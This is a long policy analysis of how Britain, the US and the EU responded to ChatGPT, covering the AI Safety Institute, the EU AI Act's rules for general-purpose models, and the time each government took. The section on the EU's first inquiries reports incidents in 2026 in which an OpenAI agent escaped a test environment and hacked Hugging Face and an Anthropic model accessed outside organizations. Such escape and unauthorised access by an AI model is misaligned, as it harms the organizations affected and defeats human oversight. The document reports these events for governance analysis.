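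### From taskforce to institute

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, but most of the work behind it predated the summit. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had become chair of the taskforce in June. Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department had one AI researcher at the time.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
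| 24 April 2023 | 145 | Sunak gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 24 May 2023 | 175 | Three companies promise early access to models |
| June 2023 | about 200 | Hogarth becomes chair |
| 2 November 2023 | 337 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | about 430 | The institute reports that testing before release has begun |
| May 2024 | about 535 | The institute has more than 30 technical researchers and publishes its first test results |
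| November 2024 | about 715 | The institute has evaluated 16 models |

Hogarth could move quickly because he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers had modeled the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines and given it the same delegated authority, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By 30 October 2023, the research team had tripled and was working with 11 outside organizations, Hogarth (2023) reported. The institute later recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, despite lower government salaries.

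Access to models was harder to arrange. In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", but his officials had not yet agreed with them on what that meant. The officials asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused because giving their most valuable property to one government would make it hard to turn down others. It soon became clear that a chat interface was enough for the planned tests, and the officials dropped the request. Some privately admitted to TIME that asking had been a mistake.

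The British side also worried about secrecy, because if testers connected to a company's computers, its staff could watch the tests and perhaps adjust the model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers found ways to work within that limit, such as asking for help with experiments on a harmless virus, because a model that can plan those can probably plan the same experiments on a dangerous one.

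*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes several kinds of test that the institute uses. Software puts hundreds of questions to a model for a quick measure of its abilities. Specialists in a particular threat then question it in depth. In "uplift" studies, the institute gives ordinary people, such as novices or computing students, a potentially harmful task and measures whether AI helps them complete it.

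Google's Gemini Ultra was one of the first models the institute tested before release, and the institute found no significant new risks in it, according to two of TIME's sources. It later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By January 2025, it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. In April 2024 it also tested models that were already public, and found that even basic tricks could defeat their safeguards.

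Ministers had a way to examine unreleased models about ten months after Sunak provided the money, and the public saw results after about thirteen months. That was fast for a new government body in a field with few specialists. It would have taken longer if Sunak had waited until the summit to start hiring, or for Parliament to pass a law.

It is less clear whether the tests made AI safer. The institute often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them, citing security and trade secrets. It never certifies a model as safe. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks. The institute also depended on the companies, which gave it a reason to avoid confronting them. Irving acknowledged that this was hard to escape under a voluntary system.

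### The American institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute while in Britain for the summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, its standards agency, which had little money for this work. In March 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute. TIME put the British institute's budget at about ten times the American one's and described NIST's offices in Maryland and Colorado as moldy.

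The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research, model access and staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In August 2024, ten months after Harris's announcement, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, whereas Britain had obtained a promise of access before it had an institute.

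The two institutes ran joint tests within months. They found that a version of Claude did better than any model they had tested before on software tasks that could speed up AI research, and that testers could routinely get around its safeguards. In October 2024, Biden directed the American institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

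Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024 put the US AI Safety Institute's future in doubt, but his administration kept it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department still wanted voluntary agreements with developers and tests for national security risks, but it also asked the center to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. The British government had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, renaming it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 (day 807).

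### More talk, or lasting capacity?

Commentators immediately disagreed about the summit. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the outcome a jumble of platitudes. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media credited Downing Street with a great event but pointed out that Biden's order contained far more detailed policy. Gill was more favourable in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, counting the attendance of Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the leading technology executives as a success. Perrigo (2023) took a middle view in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*.

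The critics were right that the texts committed governments to little beyond further discussion. They also had reason to doubt that a shared declaration would bring Washington and Beijing together. Drexel told Henshall that the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, replied that Washington and Moscow had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while remaining rivals. That shows such cooperation is possible, but unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the nuclear treaty of 1968 was binding and came with inspections.

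The institutes are the main evidence that governments built lasting capacity. By November 2024, ten of them had formed an international network, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the British one the blueprint. Other governments' institutes and independent testers now use Inspect, the free testing software that Britain released in May 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. By 2026 the institute had enough experience to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

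It is harder to judge how much of this the summit caused. Britain had already funded the taskforce, hired its first researchers and secured a promise of access, so it could have built the institute without the summit. The summit probably helped most by giving others a deadline. Seven companies published safety policies five days before it opened, and Harris had an obvious occasion to announce an American institute. The scientific report depended on the summit more directly. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024, with contributions from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and was still producing editions in 2026.

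In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request showed how fragile the British institute's access was. The institute had experienced staff, good software and three years of cooperation with the companies, but no legal right to the models.

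The Trump administration withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted only 17 days. But METR's latest estimate is that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles in under four months, so a longer interruption could have left the institute testing models that people were already using.

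### Later summits and the missing British law

Governments met again, as promised, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 (days 538 and 539). There, 16 companies committed to identifying and managing the risks of their models. Governments agreed that developers should not let models show certain abilities, such as helping with chemical weapons or evading human oversight, without safeguards. The agreement was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, though still voluntary.

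The next two summits moved away from safety, treating the dangers of frontier models as one subject among many. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public benefits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, only 15 months after Britain had persuaded China to sign one at Bletchley. India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, put more emphasis on development and wider access to the technology.

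Britain has been slower to act on the proposal at Bletchley to replace voluntary promises with law. The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, the institute's leaders wrote that the government planned to give it a legal basis. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

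Ministers had taken a smaller step the month before. They were considering how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AI Minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control. The institute had no power to stop a company that ignored that advice.

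The committee identified ten gaps in British law. Several match ideas that participants at Bletchley had put off, including controls on models during training and a duty to provide evidence of safety before release. The committee also asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

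## How the EU AI Act was amended to cover models like ChatGPT

In 2026, Britain was still considering a law on frontier AI while the EU was starting to enforce one. The original draft of the EU's AI Act had no rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. Negotiators worked out those rules in 2023, reaching agreement on 8 December (day 373). The rules began to apply to companies on 2 August 2025 (day 976), but the Commission could not punish breaches until a year later.

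### Why a law about uses left a gap

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 regulated uses of AI, so it would have put strict duties on software that screens job applicants but not on a spam filter. Both examples come from Uuk (2026), *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

The distinction relied on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use specified in the instructions and advertising by its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A company selling a hiring tool has stated a purpose, but one selling access to a language model has not, because its customers can use the same model to screen applicants, filter spam or write poems.

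Under the proposal, the strict duties would have fallen on whoever turned the model into a hiring tool. That might be a small company that had not trained the model and could not inspect the training data or repair a fault. The same fault could appear in thousands of other products built on the model.

The 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters report. Most of its references to AI-generated content were about deepfakes. Officials had prepared thoroughly, but for AI systems that each did one job. The Commission's advisers, a group of 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers, had started work in 2018, when driverless cars and facial recognition were getting the attention. A committee of the European Parliament also held nearly 50 hearings and meetings on AI, Deccan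 Herald reported.

### What the Council had written before ChatGPT

An EU law needs the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. A different country holds the Council presidency every six months, and its officials draft the compromises. Three presidencies worked on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out.

The Commission held a public consultation on its draft in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute, which later organized the pause letter, warned then that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. Uuk, who heads the institute's European policy work, writes that other respondents gave the same warning.

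Slovenia produced the first text on the subject that November. Uuk fairly presents it as the earliest hint that the Act's structure had a gap, but the text left out the developers of general-purpose systems. Under the draft, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), putting a general-purpose system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" in the law. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), anyone who gave such a system a specific purpose and sold it for that purpose would count as the provider and carry the duties instead. For example, a start-up that sold a hiring tool built on GPT-3 would have had to meet every requirement, while OpenAI would not have had to meet any.

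On 13 May 2022, a French draft deleted the exclusion and covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Developers would have to meet some of the duties themselves and help the companies that built on their systems to meet the rest. France justified this as a fair sharing of responsibility.

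The Czech presidency took over in July and had finished these provisions by late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. National ambassadors unanimously approved the whole bill on 18 November, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. Ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, but the Council had already settled the text, so it was not a response to ChatGPT.

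That text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of November 2022, defined a general-purpose system as one meant for generally applicable functions such as translation, speech recognition or question answering, so ChatGPT would have qualified. If customers might use the system for high-risk purposes, its provider would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI. Those requirements would apply only after the Commission adapted them through an implementing act, a more detailed measure that national officials vote on. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to do this. Providers would check their own compliance, keep technical documents for ten years and give information to companies that built on their systems.

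There was also an exemption for providers that ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI could have tried to qualify by forbidding high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, in ChatGPT's terms. Regulators would then have had to argue about whether a company with 100 million users had sufficient reason to expect some of them to break the rule.

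The Council had treated general-purpose AI as a possible component of a high-risk product. It had not considered that a model might be dangerous in itself, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

### Eleven days in Parliament

Parliament was behind the Council. Parliament's two lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. In November 2022 they expected their committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023.

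Tudorache told Reuters in February that the bill would not deal with generative AI in any depth, and called the subject "another discussion". He was more worried about surveillance, saying he was more afraid of Big Brother than of the Terminator. This seems to conflict with the later report that he had argued before ChatGPT's release for covering general-purpose models. He may have wanted some general rules for models but no special ones for chatbots. Still, the February remark is the better guide to what Parliament was planning because he made it at the time.

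By mid-April the plan had changed. On 17 April (day 138), the dozen members working on the bill published a letter in which they partly agreed with the pause letter and called for a world summit on advanced AI. That day, Benifei and Tudorache also proposed that companies disclose any copyrighted material they used to train generative AI. The group had a full draft by 27 April (day 148). The draft took them 11 days, according to Coulter and Mukherjee, who interviewed four of the lawmakers and two other people close to the talks.

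The negotiators disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted companies to get permission from copyright holders before training on their work, but the others rejected that as too restrictive. Some people inside and outside Parliament wanted to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, was pleased that the final compromise did neither. Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" at how easily the group had agreed.

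Because the bill was unfinished, members of Parliament could add their rules to it instead of waiting for the Commission to propose a new law. After more than a year of work on the bill, they also knew the text and each other well. If Parliament had voted in March as originally planned, the new rules would have had to wait for the negotiations with the Council.

Parliament's draft created a separate category of "foundation models". Their developers would have to look for risks early, document their work, and test the models for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Developers of generative systems such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that the content was AI-generated, according to Parliament's announcement, *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent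 AI*, as reproduced by the Bulgarian Industrial Association.

The responsible committees approved the bill on 11 May (day 162) by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The full Parliament approved it on 14 June (day 196) by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. By then, most of Parliament's political attention had moved to foundation models, according to Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023). Four months earlier, Tudorache had planned to postpone the subject.

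The EU's recognition lag was 138 days if the proposals of 17 April count as the first official step. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, had called for rules on services like ChatGPT earlier but had not put any in writing.

### The trilogue and the fight over thresholds

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission held their first trilogue on 14 June, straight after the vote, but only set out their priorities. In July they settled some of the easier parts of the bill, and in early October they failed to agree on which uses counted as high-risk. They planned to discuss general-purpose models at political level on 24 October (day 328), 45 days before the final deal, although their staff could work on the whole bill before then.

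The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of October 2023 sets out the plan of Spain, which held the presidency by then. All developers of foundation models would have to document and evaluate them and give information to companies that built on them. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to let outside testers, approved by a new AI Office, attack their models to find weaknesses. Independent auditors would check that the companies complied. Further duties would apply to general-purpose systems with more than about 10,000 business users or 45 million individual users, probably including ChatGPT.

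The Spanish officials admitted that nobody yet had the tools to measure or predict how capable such a model was, so they proposed using the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. A model above the compute threshold would count as very capable unless its developer could show otherwise, and the AI Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable. The officials acknowledged that the idea came from very recent research that covered only large language models.

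By October, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models, Deccan Herald reported. They feared the rules would hurt their own start-ups. Some members of Parliament replied that a law without such rules would be ineffective.

The next draft moved much closer to the critics' position. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* of 28 November 2023 provided for "only very limited obligations". It no longer required companies to use approved outside testers or undergo independent audits, and they could show that they complied by following a code of practice. The draft set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order of a month earlier. A model with 10,000 business users would also qualify.

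Eight days later, a new draft dated 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations and removed the test based on business users. It required model evaluation only from developers of the most advanced models, instead of from every developer. Those companies also had to carry out adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which they could do themselves. The draft exempted most open-source models, whose developers publish the weights, from several duties.

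The November version set the threshold for the top tier at 10^26 operations. Some commentators believed no model had yet reached that level, and if they were right, the tier would have been empty. The final rules cut the threshold to a tenth of that, and Gstrein and colleagues conclude that they target the biggest and most capable models that already existed.

The last round of talks lasted 36 hours and ended with a deal on 8 December (day 373). France, Germany and Italy got the outside testers and audits removed and the detailed rules replaced with a code of practice. Parliament kept binding duties for every general-purpose model. There were rumors that the open-source exemption was meant to help European companies such as Mistral, a French start-up known for open models. Mistral later drew criticism for working more closely with Microsoft.

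### The three texts compared

| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses | Providers of foundation models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Adapted version of the high-risk requirements; information for companies that build on the system | Finding and reducing risks, testing, documentation | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
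| Extra duties | None | For generative AI: disclosing copyrighted training material and AI-made content | For systemic risk: evaluation, adversarial testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| Where the details go | A Commission act within 18 months | Mostly in the law itself | A code of practice |

The law defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate other models using seven criteria in an annex, one of which keeps the earlier figure of 10,000 business users.

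Developers of open-source models need only a copyright policy and a summary of training content, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The final text combines provisions from different stages of the negotiations. The Council's position already included documentation and help for downstream companies before ChatGPT was released. Parliament added the disclosure of training content during eleven days in April 2023. The compute threshold and the division of models into two tiers by capability date from the autumn of 2023.

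### From the deal to the first enforceable rule

Lawyers and translators then turned the deal into a finished law. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May (day 538). The EU published it on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August (day 610). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had expected it to enter into force in May or June, according to its March 2024 timeline.

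The Act bound hardly anyone when it entered into force. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025 (day 795), and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 (day 976). If the Council's final approval is taken as the date of decision, the EU had a decision lag of 400 days and an implementation lag of 438 days.

The Commission's AI Office used the time to organize the code of practice. Nearly a thousand companies, academics and other groups took part in the drafting. The code came out on 10 July 2025 (day 953), about ten weeks after the legal deadline and just over three weeks before the duties applied. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and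 security, according to Uuk.

For the first year, a company that ignored its duties was breaking the law but faced no penalty from the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 (day 1,341), the Commission has been able to fine companies, demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 (day 1,706) to comply.

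The AI Office had more than 125 employees by July 2026 and expected to grow to at least 140. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and it has to keep up with every major developer in the world.

Meanwhile, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses, which had been due to apply in August 2026, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Council of the EU (2026) noted in April that it and Parliament had also agreed to use the amending bill to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The rules for those models, a later addition to the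 Act, therefore took effect before the high-risk rules that the Commission had designed the law around in 2021.

### The first inquiries

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, and by 26 August 2026 (day 1,365) it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak called the requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

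The requests followed several incidents that summer in which AI models broke into other organizations' computers. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

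Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October (day 1,414). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies in early December, and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. But developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use.

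Much may depend on whether each model was already on sale when it broke out. If it was, the Commission can argue that the developer's duties also covered the tests, but the exemption looks stronger if the model was still internal. The exemption would then be a serious limitation, since a company's most capable model is often one it has not released.

The Commission could still ask about the same companies' released models, and about whether their security is generally adequate. A formal investigation would let the Commission, and eventually the EU courts, decide where research ends.

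### Was the EU blindsided?

Two members of the European Parliament supported Deccan Herald's claim that ChatGPT had "blindsided" Brussels. Tudorache said it had revealed a "blind spot", and Hahn concluded that lawmakers would "always be lagging behind the speed of technology". Critics of the Act have often repeated this account since.

Uuk calls this story tidy but incomplete. Stakeholders had pointed out the gap in 2021, and the Council had agreed to fill it before most officials had heard of ChatGPT. In Uuk's view, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore", and the EU responded as a legislature should, by revising its bill. Uuk helped to shape these provisions and has an interest in defending them, but the dates are right. Even the Deccan Herald article mentions that the Council had just agreed to regulate general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released.

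The drafts support Uuk's claim that officials knew about the gap, but give less support to the idea of steady adaptation. The first proposal, from Slovenia, would have exempted the developers. The Council's final position left the substance to a later Commission act and let companies opt out. In February 2023, when ChatGPT had about 100 million users, Parliament's negotiator intended to leave generative AI largely aside. The Council's text did not include the compute threshold, adversarial testing or incident reports, which are now the most important duties for companies like OpenAI.

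ChatGPT surprised Parliament more than it surprised the Council. Both had considered who should be responsible when a general-purpose system ends up in a risky product, but hardly anyone drafting the law had thought about risks from the model itself. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have contained something close to the Council's articles, and the AI Office would have had little basis for asking OpenAI about an escaped agent.

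The revision also addressed dangers that few ChatGPT users would have worried about in 2023. An explanatory passage in the draft of 6 December 2023 lists cyberattacks, loss of human control, models that copy themselves and models that use tools to interfere with infrastructure. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, feared that the text might end up "prehistorical", but this part has remained relevant, since the incidents of 2026 involved two of the dangers on the list.

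### Did haste harm the text?

The December draft shows signs of haste. One clause let the AI Office classify a model whose capabilities were equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", but the drafters had deleted the old point (b), on business users, and the clause had itself become point (b), so it referred to itself. The open-source exemption referred to a paragraph 1(e) that no longer existed. Editors corrected both errors before publication.

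Negotiators cut the threshold by a factor of ten in eight days, and neither draft gives a reason for the number chosen. Gstrein and colleagues find the rule "overly precise" compared with the vague criteria around it. They suspect that legislators stopped considering technical details and simply gave officials the means to start investigating the largest models.

That may have been a sensible decision, since nobody had a better test of capability in 2023 and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The drawback is that officials and company representatives have settled much of what the law means in practice, in a code that no parliament voted on. Parliament might have written more of the detail into the Act with another six months, but its members faced elections in June 2024. A bill that missed that deadline would have passed to new negotiators, with France, Germany and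 Italy still opposed to strict rules.

More time would not necessarily have produced better rules either. The Commission, Parliament and the Council spent far longer on the high-risk part of the Act but still had to postpone it. The research exemption that now complicates the Commission's inquiries also dates from the slow phase. Slovenia's presidency put an early version into the bill in November 2021, and negotiators extended the idea to general-purpose models two years later. The Commission's best response to the exemption may be the word "development" in the list of risks that companies must assess. Negotiators added that word after the draft of 28 November 2023, in the last, most hurried days of the talks.

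## How long each response took and why

Of the governments that imposed duties on AI companies, the EU took by far the longest, even though its negotiators rushed the last days of talks on the AI Act. The table sorts the main actions into talk, promises, binding measures and working institutions.

| Action | Date | Day | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearings in the US Congress | 8 March 2023 | 98 | Talk |
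| Italy's emergency order | 30 March 2023 | 120 | Binding measure |
| White House meeting with four chief executives | 4 May 2023 | 155 | Talk |
| Seven companies' commitments at the White House | 21 July 2023 | 233 | Promise |
| China's generative AI measures take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 | Binding measure |
| Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Binding measure, not yet in force for companies |
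| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 336 | Talk |
| Political deal on the EU AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 | Binding measure, not yet in force |
| US developers must report to the Commerce Department | 29 January 2024 | 425 | Binding measure |
| Britain's institute reports testing models before release | February 2024 | about 430 | Working institution |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | Binding measure |
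| The Commission can fine and inspect | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | Binding measure with penalties |

Governments took some hard actions before easier ones. Italy's regulator restricted ChatGPT five weeks before the White House met the companies. The companies' promises were unenforceable, but they came later than one might expect because officials had to negotiate the wording.

### Where the time went

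The EU's recognition lag was 138 days, from ChatGPT's release to 17 April 2023, when Parliament's negotiators proposed their first rules for generative AI. The decision lag was 235 days, up to the December deal. Implementation took 603 days until the duties for general-purpose models applied, and another 365 until the Commission could punish a breach of them:

*138 + 235 + 603 + 365 = 1,341 days*

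The December deal counts as the decision here because it settled what companies would have to do, although the Council's final vote came 165 days later. On that basis, 72 percent of the EU's lag came after the decision. Legal review, translation and the final votes took 237 days, until the Act entered into force. The remaining 731 days, more than half of the EU's total lag, were grace periods that legislators deliberately wrote into the Act, one before the duties applied and another before the penalties did.

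The recognition figure is the least certain of the four. National ambassadors had approved the Council's articles on general-purpose AI on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out, and Slovenia had put the subject into the bill a year before that. If the ambassadors' vote counts as the first official step, the EU's recognition lag was minus 12 days and its decision lag was 385. The total is still 1,341 days, because changing the date of the first step only shifts days between recognition and decision.

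The right figure depends on what officials had to recognize. The Council's text dealt with general-purpose systems inside risky products, while Parliament's draft of April 2023 was the first to make developers look for dangers in the model itself. The 138-day figure fits the rules on dangerous models, which matter most to companies like OpenAI. The negative figure is fairer for the duty to help companies that build on a model.

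The White House had a recognition lag of 155 days, up to the meeting with the chief executives, and a decision lag of 179. The duty to report took effect 91 days after Biden signed the order:

*155 + 179 + 91 = 425 days*

The regulation meant to make the reports routine has no implementation lag to measure, because it was not yet final when Trump revoked the order on day 782. The Commerce Department had published a draft on day 651.

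The same split for the other main responses shows where governments differed:

| Response | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 110 | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| China's measures | 132 | 93 | 33 | 258 |
| Executive order, to the reporting duty | 155 | 179 | 91 | 425 |
| Britain's institute, to the first reported tests | 103 | 42 | about 285 | about 430 |
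| EU AI Act, to the duties for general-purpose models | 138 | 235 | 603 | 976 |

These governments all took their first steps between 13 March and 4 May 2023, with recognition lags of 103 to 155 days. They therefore noticed ChatGPT at roughly the same time. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause in AI training both came out in March, which may explain part of the clustering. The decision and implementation lags varied far more. The EU's duties for general-purpose models came 551 days after the American reporting duty, and the EU's longer implementation lag accounts for 512 of those days.

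### Testing the explanations

Existing legal powers explain much of the difference in speed. Italy relied on the GDPR, China's regulators on data and cybersecurity laws, and Biden on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Every binding measure in the table that took effect before day 976 rested on an older law, and the one that needed a new law came last. Britain had no suitable law and chose not to write one, so its AI Safety Institute had to ask companies for access to their models.

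But having an existing power doesn't explain why a regulator used it. Every data protection authority in the EU had the same power as Italy's to halt processing, but the others that looked into ChatGPT that spring opened inquiries without ordering a stop. The US Federal Trade Commission also had a broad power and a case, but it has not publicly required OpenAI to change anything. The Garante, Italy's authority, could act first and investigate later, and its president was willing to sign the order alone.

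A draft already under way helped the EU and China. Parliament could add to an open bill, and Chinese regulators could copy parts of their rules on synthetic media. The Commission did not have to prepare a new proposal, which had taken about three years the first time, counting from when its advisers started work in 2018. But the EU's draft shortened only the decision lag, not the 968 days that followed. In Washington, dozens of earlier bills did not help because senators started over with forums.

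The number of people or bodies that had to agree best fits how long each decision took. Political scientists call them "veto players". Italy's order needed one signature at first, and the decision took at most ten days. Britain's prime minister could fund a taskforce without a new law, and did so in 42 days. Seven Chinese government bodies took 93 days to decide on their measures, the White House and its departments took 179, and the EU's Parliament and Council, with the Commission taking part, took 235. A US statute needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and usually the president, and Congress has not passed a general AI law.

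This ranking is based on only six cases, and the measures were not equally ambitious. Italy's order covered one company and four complaints, while the AI Act covered the use of AI across the European Union. Broader measures need more people's consent partly because they affect more people, so it is impossible to tell from these cases how much of the delay came from the number of vetoes and how much from the size of the task.

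In-house expertise was a poor predictor of how quickly governments responded. The White House's advisers had followed AI closely since 2021, but it had the longest recognition lag in the table. Parliament's negotiators drafted their rules in eleven days. The Garante did not need to understand neural networks to notice that ChatGPT's website had no age check.

Expertise mattered more for the content of the rules and for carrying them out. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) point out that companies with their own interests hold much of the knowledge, because few universities can afford the computing power, and that this knowledge can go out of date within months. Britain's department had one AI researcher in June 2023 and needed most of a year to hire a team and arrange access to unreleased models. The EU was even slower to find specialists, appointing its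 scientific panel on advanced models only in June 2026, according to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. That was less than two months before the Commission could start imposing fines.

Public attention probably explains why so many governments acted in the same spring. A hand-coded list of AI regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 averages 0.15 events a month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 a month after it. Stanford HAI counted 25 AI-related U.S. federal regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

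These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The monthly rates amount to about 14 events in almost eight years and 37 in the next three, so including or excluding a few events would change the ratio. Statistical tests on the same data could not establish whether public interest led to regulation or whether attention, AI progress and lawmaking happened to rise together. Both counts also measure the amount of activity, so a strategy document or a minor rule can count as much as a ban.

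Voters also cared less about AI than the headlines of 2023 suggested. AI policy was "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 US election, according to McGuire's article *The Coming AI Backlash* for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and it did not appear in Gallup's list of the problems Americans consider most important. Members of Congress heard a great deal about ChatGPT but had little to fear from voters if they did nothing.

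Some governments were also afraid of acting alone. The Times interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, and reported obstacles including geopolitical divisions and a reluctance to fall behind in a race for economic and military power. Many countries were waiting for the United States and China to set the tone. France, Germany and Italy had a similar worry in 2023 when they resisted strict rules for general-purpose models. This worry affected the AI Act's strictness more visibly than its timing, since the talks still ended within eight weeks of the dispute becoming public.

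### Policy windows and the pacing problem

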